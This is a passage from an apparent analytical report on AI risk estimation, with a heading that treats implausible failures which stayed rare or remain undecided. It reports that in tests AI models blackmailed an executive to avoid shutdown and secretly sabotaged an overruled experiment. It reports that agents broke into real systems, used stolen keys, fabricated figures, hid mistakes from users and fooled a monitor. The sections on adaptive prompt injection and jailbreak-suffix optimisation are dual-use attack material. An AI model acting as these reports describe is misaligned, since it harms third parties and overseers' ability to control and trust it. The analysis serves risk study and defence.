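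### Ten thousand answers to the same request

A small p is also hard to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. They then collected 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness turned on.

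| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try (%) | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

A tester who took one answer per request would have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe. With more answers per request, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after about 1,000 tries it gave them to more.

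No ordinary user would ask the same question 10,000 times. But a popular model may receive similar questions from 10,000 people, and each of them gets a fresh draw. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues illustrate this with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They correctly say that the model would produce one harmful answer a day on average. They then write the formula for the chance of at least one harmful answer and set it approximately equal to one, which blurs two different quantities. If the queries are independent, that chance is

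1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

When failures average one a day, some days have two or more and about 37% have none. The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are nearly the same only when failures are rare. The chance of at least one is 9.5% when the expected number is 0.1, and 95% when it is three. The expected number is more useful for a minor failure, whose harm adds up over time. For a failure that could cause irreversible damage the first time it happens, a developer needs to know the chance of at least one.

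The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the 74% figure. Angell and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer through error alone. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because it found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. But its error rate may differ between models, so someone should read a sample of the flagged answers before relying on the exact percentages.

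Collecting 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduced this cost with a statistical method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gave harmful answers much more often, then corrected for the change:

estimated p = average of h(x) × P(x) / U(x)

Here x is an answer sampled from the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 if the judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and U(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each harmful answer. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about that size from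 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own models but outside testers often can't.

It also allowed them to study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A p measured on a single wording can therefore be almost useless for predicting what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

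### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

A developer can't test every wording, but a test of a few hundred queries gives more information than a count of failures. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each query in a small test would elicit a failure, then used those probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The worst query in a set of 1,000 will usually be more dangerous than the worst in a set of 100. If the maximum grows in a regular way as the set gets larger, a developer can extend the trend. Jones and colleagues first converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

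s = −log(−log p)

They then assumed that the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × s(n) + b

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the chance that one response to a particular query shows the unwanted behaviour, and log is the natural logarithm.
- s is the query's score, which rises with p.
- n is the number of queries in the set.
- s(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, so it serves as a forecast of the highest score among n queries.
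- a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from the ten highest scores in the small test. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.

To forecast, the developer puts in a larger n, solves for s(n) and converts the score back into a probability. The formula rearranges to a power law like the one for many-shot jailbreaking.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the most dangerous one in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Extending the line gives a probability of about one in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

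Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude that did not refuse harmful requests wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers treated small parts of these sets as the test and larger parts as the deployment. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% did.

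An error of a factor of ten might change a decision about release, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean a true risk of one in 100. But the method erred more often by overestimating the risk, and underestimated it in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%, probably because most of the scores came from ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the few worst ones.

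In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling full answers but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would pass 50%. Nobody has tested the method on a deployment of billions of queries, because nobody could generate that many.

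### When the inputs change

These forecasts allow for growth in N, but they assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and name two ways it can fail. Adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and people may use a more capable model in new settings.

The assumption failed in all three episodes. In each case the developer needed a different kind of sample rather than a larger one. More English requests from early 2023 would not have shown how GPT-4 handled Zulu. A test limited to prompts under 4,000 tokens could not include an attack that needed 70,000. A chatbot that read only its own user's messages had never received an instruction planted by a stranger, so its developer had no elicitation probabilities from which to forecast how such an instruction would affect it.

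Angell and colleagues' own forecasts have a milder version of this problem. They used 30% of their rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting responses to another wording of a familiar request is easier than predicting responses to a new topic.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in current traffic, update the forecast and estimate how long the deployment can continue at low risk. This would work well for gradual changes in traffic, such as more people writing in Burmese, but would give little warning of a change that happens in a single day, such as the launch of a browsing tool.

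### Attackers who copy whatever works

Attackers can also change q in response to p. They drop inputs that fail and repeat those that succeed, so q can jump once others learn of a working attack. A Zulu speaker, by contrast, keeps writing in Zulu whether or not the model's safeguards work in that language.

A rough calculation shows how sudden this can be. An attack on many agents pays off if

m × p × v > c

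where m is the number of agents the attacker can reach, p is the chance of success with each, v is the gain from one success and c is the cost. Suppose an attacker pays $150 for a month's use of an injection tool, the price of one advertised on a criminal forum, and can email 100,000 agents. If each success is worth $10, the attacker needs 15 successes to break even, which requires a p of 0.015%. If p is slightly below that, the attack loses money. If it is slightly above, anyone with $150 can make a profit. The numbers are invented apart from the price, but they also show how defences can help twice. Pushing p below the break-even point makes each attack less likely to work and gives attackers a reason to stop trying.

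Copying is already visible on web pages, though mostly for harmless purposes. Khodayari and colleagues found the same instruction, for an AI system to repeat a fixed phrase forever, on 1,018 hosts. They describe most of the injections as static text that does not adapt to the agent reading it. They think this probably explains part of the low success rate, and warn against treating that rate as a long-term ceiling.

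Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed list of known attacks or a generic attack program. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that repeatedly proposed new text, scored the results and revised the most promising versions. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

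Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defences meant to stop prompt injections by making the user's request clearer to the model. Spotlighting marks outside material so that the model can tell it apart from trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence. In an online contest, more than 500 participants found 265 attacks that beat Spotlighting and 178 that beat Prompt Sandwiching.

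If attacks on the million agents in the earlier example succeeded 95% of the time, the agents would follow about 770 planted instructions a day instead of eight, even with N and q unchanged.

This is an upper estimate of the danger, because Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker large amounts of computing power and did not ask how much each attack would cost. They also saw the result of every attempt. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what an agent did with it, though they can often subscribe to the same agent and practise on it.

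*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test in which an AI attacker revised its injections over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. All the defences that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked every secret within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. The only defence that worked was a filter in ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easiest to build when the developer knows exactly which information must stay secret. It is harder to build one that recognises every purchase an agent should not make or email it should not send.

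### Judgements with their conditions attached

A judgement about how plausible a failure is will be easier to correct if developers write down the conditions it depends on and retest when one of them changes. In early 2023, a developer could have written entries like these for the three failures.

| Judgement | Conditions | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in Zulu will rarely get useful answers. | The model understands little Zulu, and few Zulu speakers use the product. | A new model does better on Zulu ability tests, or use of the language passes a set level. |
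| Nobody can use hundreds of examples to override the safety training. | The context window holds 4,000 tokens. | The window grows, or a new training method changes how quickly the model learns from examples. |
| A stranger's text cannot make the model do serious harm. | The model reads only what its user types, and it can only reply with text. | The product gains access to web pages, emails, files or payments. |

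The tests would have cost little compared with training a new model. Some triggers are also easy to notice, since a company knows when it has lengthened the context window or added a browser. Noticing changes among users and attackers takes more effort because someone has to keep measuring them.

A list like this covers only the conditions its author thought of. A developer who had never considered planted instructions would not have written the third entry. Retesting on a fixed schedule with new testers gives some protection against this, as does a rule that developers reopen the judgement whenever an outsider reports a successful attack, even one that looks contrived.

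### Safety cases that developers keep up to date

Companies in other industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, use a formal version of this practice called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough to make a system safe.

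A safety case sets an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million. It includes arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that states when they hold. Plausibility judgements belong in the scope. Buhl and colleagues want developers to list there which changes to the system or its use require a new case, how long the case remains valid, and what it assumes, for example that a safeguard resists jailbreaks.

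One proposal describes a safety case as a living document. A developer that estimates how often its model refuses harmful requests should compare the estimate with what happens after release, and update the case at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak or a significant improvement to the model. The proposal's sample case allows for a year of expected progress in getting more out of the model, and for further training that uses over 10% of the original computing power. Once improvements exceed this allowance, the developer must prepare a new case.

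*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) has a stricter rule for systems in which several AI agents interact, requiring the company to recertify the system after any change to its resources, model, prompt or rules. This would catch changes that look too small to matter, but a company that edits its prompts every week would have to repeat the tests every week. The rule covers only changes to the system itself, so a jailbreak that starts to circulate among users would need a separate trigger, like the one Buhl and colleagues propose.

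Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a full example for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A well-paid red team tries to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ P(t) f(t) dt

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
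- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- P(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it.
- f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend.

The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries. Safeguards reduce it by forcing people to spend part of their time getting around them. The formula is close to N × q × p with damage added, since *a* represents the number of risky inputs and the integral represents the chance of failure.

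The imaginary developer tests before release and keeps testing afterwards. Its red team searches the internet for new methods and can buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation where a jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so one month was enough. Clymer and colleagues stress that the month is arbitrary and their numbers are uncertain. A month would be far too slow for harm that takes days to carry out.

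The simulation also holds a, the rate at which people try to cause harm, constant when the new jailbreak makes P(t) jump. This leaves out attackers who copy whatever works. If news of the jailbreak drew them in, the risk would pass the limit sooner, and the developer might have much less than three months.

In their example, Clymer and colleagues call data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful data in a model's training set, "an implausible threat" because nobody able to do it would want to help novices. They also set aside the possibility that a model behaves well only while testers are watching, partly because current models do not seem able to do this reliably. Both judgements were reasonable for that example, but the second depends on model ability and could become outdated with the next release. Clymer and colleagues recommend revisiting all assumptions but set no specific condition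 for retesting either of these.

Safety cases take time and money, especially for companies that don't already keep careful records. Clymer and colleagues also warn that very cautious estimates may amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. Staff who have had several false alarms may pay less attention to the next one. Buhl and colleagues report an older criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence either way, although most practitioners consider safety cases effective.

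Red-team results are also hard to convert into estimates of risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages, since real attackers may put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. According to the paper, current methods can measure how difficult a dangerous ability is to reach, but relating this to overall risk needs more research.

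Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for managing their models' risks. Buhl and colleagues counted four in October 2024. Those frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and required stronger safeguards once a model crossed one. Such a threshold can prompt a new test when a model becomes more capable, but it would not prompt one when the number of Burmese users grows, and it might not when an existing model is given an email tool.

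The frameworks also focused on catastrophic risks. Buhl and colleagues give examples such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $200,000 theft through a trading bot, or an unsafe answer about self-harm in Swahili, falls far below that level. Developers need separate triggers for these smaller failures, and the staff who would notice them may work in customer support or fraud prevention rather than on the safety team.

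## Implausible failures that stayed rare or are undecided

A developer deciding how much retesting is worthwhile would want to know how often implausible failures become common. Harmful requests in Zulu, many-shot jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection can't be used to estimate this, because this report included them as examples of failures thought to have spread. If researchers published 40 kinds of failure in 2023 that a sensible developer would have called implausible, and three later became common, the developer would have been right about 37 of the 40. If researchers published only four, and the same three became common, the developer would have been right about one of the four. Studying only the three that spread would not show which case was true.

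### A fairer test

A fairer test would start from a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers could collect every new kind of failure published in 2023 and rate its plausibility using only what people knew that year. They would then look for each failure in real use one, two and three years later, using a fixed definition of "common". Raters in 2026 would struggle to ignore what had happened since, so rating this year's failures now and checking them in 2029 would be better.

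Such a study would still have to decide what counts as one kind of failure. Harmful requests in Zulu and in Hmong could count as one entry or two, and splitting entries changes the percentage. Jailbreaks would also be hard to follow up on without the companies' logs.

A few studies come close to this. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, compares the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks on AI systems with how people use AI in practice. That is a good way to find unrealistic assumptions, but it does not count attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews a public list of supposedly real attacks kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In one group of cases, academics had attacked real products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.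 But the list covers only attacks that someone had already carried out, so it leaves out failures that nobody ever exploited.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) started from the research instead. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they reviewed all 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars. These papers are close to the list a fairer test needs, but the researchers used them to examine how people study attacks and did not track whether each attack was later used.

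### Stop signs that cars might miss

The best-known failure that seems to have stayed rare involves road signs. Researchers can make an image classifier err by slightly changing a picture's pixels in a direction calculated from the classifier's weights. By 2017 they had shown that some altered pictures still worked after being printed and photographed with a phone. This raised the possibility that a self-driving car would fail to recognise a stop sign that looks normal to a person.

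Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that movement would protect the car, because an approaching camera sees the sign from many distances and angles. They altered photographs of stop signs using three methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which YOLO, a program that locates objects in images, found the sign.

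| Printed sign | From 0.5 m (%) | From 1.5 m (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 |
| Altered in one large step | 57 | 29 |
| Altered in many small steps | 29 | 27 |
| Altered by a search for a small change that works | 34 | 33 |

At 0.5 metres, two of the methods roughly halved detection. At 1.5 metres none of them had much effect, but YOLO was already missing 72% of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent. When the researchers attacked a separate sign classifier, the one-step method worked better from farther away, cutting recognition from 30% to 7%. The results support the claim that these attacks depended on distance, but they are much weaker support for the advice in the paper's title.

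The text was more qualified than the title. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an example that worked from most viewpoints. If nobody could, they saw a good prospect that such attacks would become "a curiosity with little practical impact". This is closer to an explicit dismissal than anything OpenAI wrote about Zulu or Anthropic wrote about long prompts.

An answer came within about a week. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary altered images were fragile. Enlarging one altered picture of a cat by 0.2% was enough to make the classifier see a cat again. But an attacker could allow for such changes while designing the picture. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, searched for the altered object x′ that maximised

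E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original object and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is a random change of viewpoint, lighting or camera noise, and E is the average over many such changes. P is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label, d measures how different the altered object looks, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. An ordinary attack optimizes for a single view, while averaging over many changes means the search has to find a pattern that still works from other viewpoints.

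The researchers 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier was meant to label a rifle and a baseball that it was meant to label an espresso, then took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten.

This refuted the idea that changing viewpoints would always protect a classifier. But fooling a known classifier with photographs of a turtle doesn't show that such examples are a practical concern in real-world systems, though Athalye and colleagues wrote that they had shown this "conclusively". They had full access to the classifier's weights, and a car also has to find a sign in a street scene before labelling it.

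Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the researchers who had said there was no need to worry, soon closed part of this gap. In December 2017, their paper *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* described stop signs that fooled a detector in video. They stuck each of three printed patterns onto a real stop sign and drove past it. Two of the patterns hid the sign only occasionally. The third worked better, but it was much more extreme and any passer-by would notice it.

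### Why the signs stayed in the laboratory

The technical claim lasted about a week for classifiers and five months for detectors. The practical prediction has held up much better, largely for a reason the first paper did not give. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Wind also blows signs over, so car designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

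Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who could make only tiny changes to a randomly chosen picture. They looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. They did find plenty of people trying to fool classifiers by cruder means, such as spammers who drew text into images from scratch and people streaming pirated films who cropped the picture or filmed a television screen.

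Apruzzese and colleagues later saw the same preference in data from a security company's phishing detector, which checks websites for signs of fraud. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages. They found that most of these looked unlike anything in its training data, and that others used tricks people had known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a similar detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and relied only on its knowledge of phishing. Contestants and criminals have different aims, but those who understood the task had little need for calculus in either setting.

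Commercial cars have also proved harder to fool than laboratory models. Some early attacks succeeded, including one that *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presents as the first on a commercial system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, then tested published methods for hiding signs on four car models from major brands. The attack had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Errors in reproducing the attacks probably weren't the cause, since the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the academic models.

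This is partly because these cars keep a detected sign in memory, usually until they pass it. To hide a sign, an attacker has to prevent detection at every moment when the car might detect it. If each of ten moments gave an independent 90% chance of success, the attack would work only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the time. Successive camera images are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a high success rate on single images can mislead.

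The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. With a 10% chance at each of ten moments, that attack would work 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested the cars only against attacks that hide signs, so their low figure does not cover false signs. One of those attacks worked every time on one function of a particular car, so the average understates the risk for that car.

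### Searching for real attacks

Researchers do not appear to have documented a malicious attack on a car with a computer-designed sign by 2026. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm, and found no incidents caused by inputs altered to fool a model. The database includes IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), but that article is about research. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the database had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026, so the original search covered a much smaller record.

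More recent statements don't always rest on new searches. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues when it repeats that no concrete evidence shows real attackers computing gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their own presentation by asking whether real attackers do this and answering that they could not prove it yet. A crash caused by a sticker on a sign might also look like an ordinary accident, particularly if someone removed the sticker.

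Still, anyone with a printer could have attempted this attack over those nine years, and many of the failed tests on commercial cars used the strongest published methods. It is therefore more likely that the attack stayed rare than that it became common without being noticed.

### Jailbreaks made of odd characters

Computer-optimised jailbreak suffixes adapt the same calculation to text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method. A program adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and calculates which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The final string often looks like gibberish. This calculation requires a model's weights, but some strings found using downloadable models also worked on commercial chatbots,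 whose weights were secret.

Strings that make a chatbot give forbidden answers looked more threatening than a doctored stop sign, because anyone can paste in a string that an expert has found. But a simple filter can catch these strings, and a user can avoid the filter by writing a persuasive story in ordinary English instead.

There is much less evidence about the real use of meaningless strings than there is for road signs. Khodayari and colleagues searched for familiar phrases, so they would have missed such strings. Unit 42's data on how attackers disguise their attacks fit the view that attackers prefer readable text, but the data cover only web pages.

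The method behind the gibberish suffixes has stayed in use longer than the suffixes themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies it to software that detects malicious files. The paper notes that a real attacker might replace the method's calculation with random changes and keep whichever works best. Automated attackers such as Shade work in a similar way. Dismissing "gibberish suffixes" in 2023 therefore seems to have been right so far, but it would have been wrong to dismiss all jailbreaks found by a program, which developers now have to test against.

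### Blackmail at an invented company

It is too early to say whether misconduct by agents will become common in deployment. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, a model handling email at an invented company learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

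*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the post, in which Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in real deployments. Anthropic had also designed the scenarios to leave the models few ways to reach their goals without doing harm. The inbox contained a shutdown notice, a secret and almost nothing else, which would be unusual in a real office. The 96% is therefore a failure rate in one rare situation and doesn't measure how often agents encounter it.

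In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticized research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that people did not intend, more broadly. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers read too many human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They warned that AI research could repeat these mistakes and recommended more rigorous methods.

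The objection to relying on anecdotes is strong, because a single transcript can't show how often a behaviour occurs or what causes it. The objection to attributing human traits to AI matters less for some practical purposes. An ape that only imitates signing hasn't learned a language, but a blackmail email can cause harm even if the agent that sent it was only imitating a blackmailer.

In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues answered part of the criticism in a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They counted outcomes over 20 runs per model and warned readers against ranking models by the results. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment, and the project leader overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one run. The other ten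 models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes blocked or changed the work and told the team.

Finding no cases in 20 runs is weak reassurance about any one model, because a model that secretly sabotaged the work 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing none. The high figure for Gemini also calls for caution, because the researchers were deliberately searching for failures and developed this scenario partly against Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and four of the other eight, too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

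Anthropic says its newer models no longer attempt blackmail, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Lynch and colleagues also mention substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Developers can train against a published scenario, so progress on it is weaker evidence about how models behave in situations nobody has written down.

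A real case does resemble the blackmail test. According to Lynch and colleagues, an agent running on OpenClaw, a system that gives models broad permissions, proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. As in the test, the agent tried to coerce a person who was blocking its task, but it used public criticism instead of threatening to reveal an affair, and no one had threatened to shut it down.

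### Break-ins that began as tests

The more serious cases of 2026 involved computer intrusions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in July, models taking cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and could read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

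Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. A later search found a fourth incident. In all four, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that the internet was real. Claude Mythos 5 did the most damage. It uploaded a malicious package to the public store that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password or key from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

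Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this as the explanation for the model's actions. Anthropic then reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the model's recklessness and its biased reading of the evidence.

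Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions on live systems in a separate case, where the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to careless testers who leave a connection open by mistake.

In September OpenAI disclosed six less dramatic cases. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that was asked for a California county's earnings figures. The model found someone's access key online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. Another model had worked out a list of lakes correctly but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file and cited that. During training, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote themselves notes to hide mistakes from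 the user.

### One failure or several

Whether these events confirm the artificial tests depends on how broadly one defines the failure. Agents in real systems have broken limits to finish their tasks several times, with real victims, but none of these cases involved an agent blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down.

There are good reasons to treat the four Claude incidents separately from the blackmail scenario, in which the model acted against the company it worked for. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to escape oversight and no coordination between agents. It concluded that they were more severe forms of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. A developer could reduce some of this recklessness by stating clearly which systems are off limits. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went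 ahead much less often. Clearer instructions would do little to stop an agent that understands the rule and breaks it secretly.

The notes by GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to separate from the tests, because they involve concealment from the user. But they arose in training, and Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that the six cases came largely from development and testing. The word "deployment" fits all these cases awkwardly, because a company whose database an agent has entered suffers the same loss whether the agent was a product or an experiment.

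### How rare the misconduct is

The incident rate in Anthropic's figures depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, or about one incident in 120 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet found three incidents, or one in 47,000. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

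These numbers can all be right. In the formula N × q × p, the failure was rare because q was small, since few agents had an impossible task, an open connection and no safeguards against hacking. When agents did face those conditions, p was high. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack a system and extra safeguards are running. This judgement of plausibility has clear conditions, and would need to be reviewed if customers began giving agents hacking tasks on live networks.

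Milder misconduct is more frequent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferring data without permission in fewer than 0.0002%. At a million responses a day, those limits would allow up to 100 cases of the first and two of the second. The figures exclude any cases the monitor didn't recognise. In Anthropic's later tests, one kind of monitor missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

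No comparable figure covers the whole industry. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its six reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the company acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. A rise in disclosures could therefore come from worse behaviour, wider use of agents or more honest reporting.

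### What might separate the cases

The table compares the six failures on four features that might explain why some spread.

| Failure | Cost to an attacker | Who gains | Access needed | Growing ability it depends on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Under a cent per request | People who want a forbidden answer; ordinary speakers need no motive | A chatbot | Understanding more languages | High exposure, unknown number of attacks |
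| Many-shot jailbreaking | Hundreds of examples | People who want a forbidden answer | Usually a developer's account | Reading longer prompts | High exposure, unknown number of attacks |
| Indirect prompt injection | One line of text | Job applicants, thieves, website owners | Anything an agent reads | Browsing and using tools | Many documented attempts |
| Altered road signs | Expertise and printing | Almost nobody | A public road | None for the standard attack | Apparently rare |
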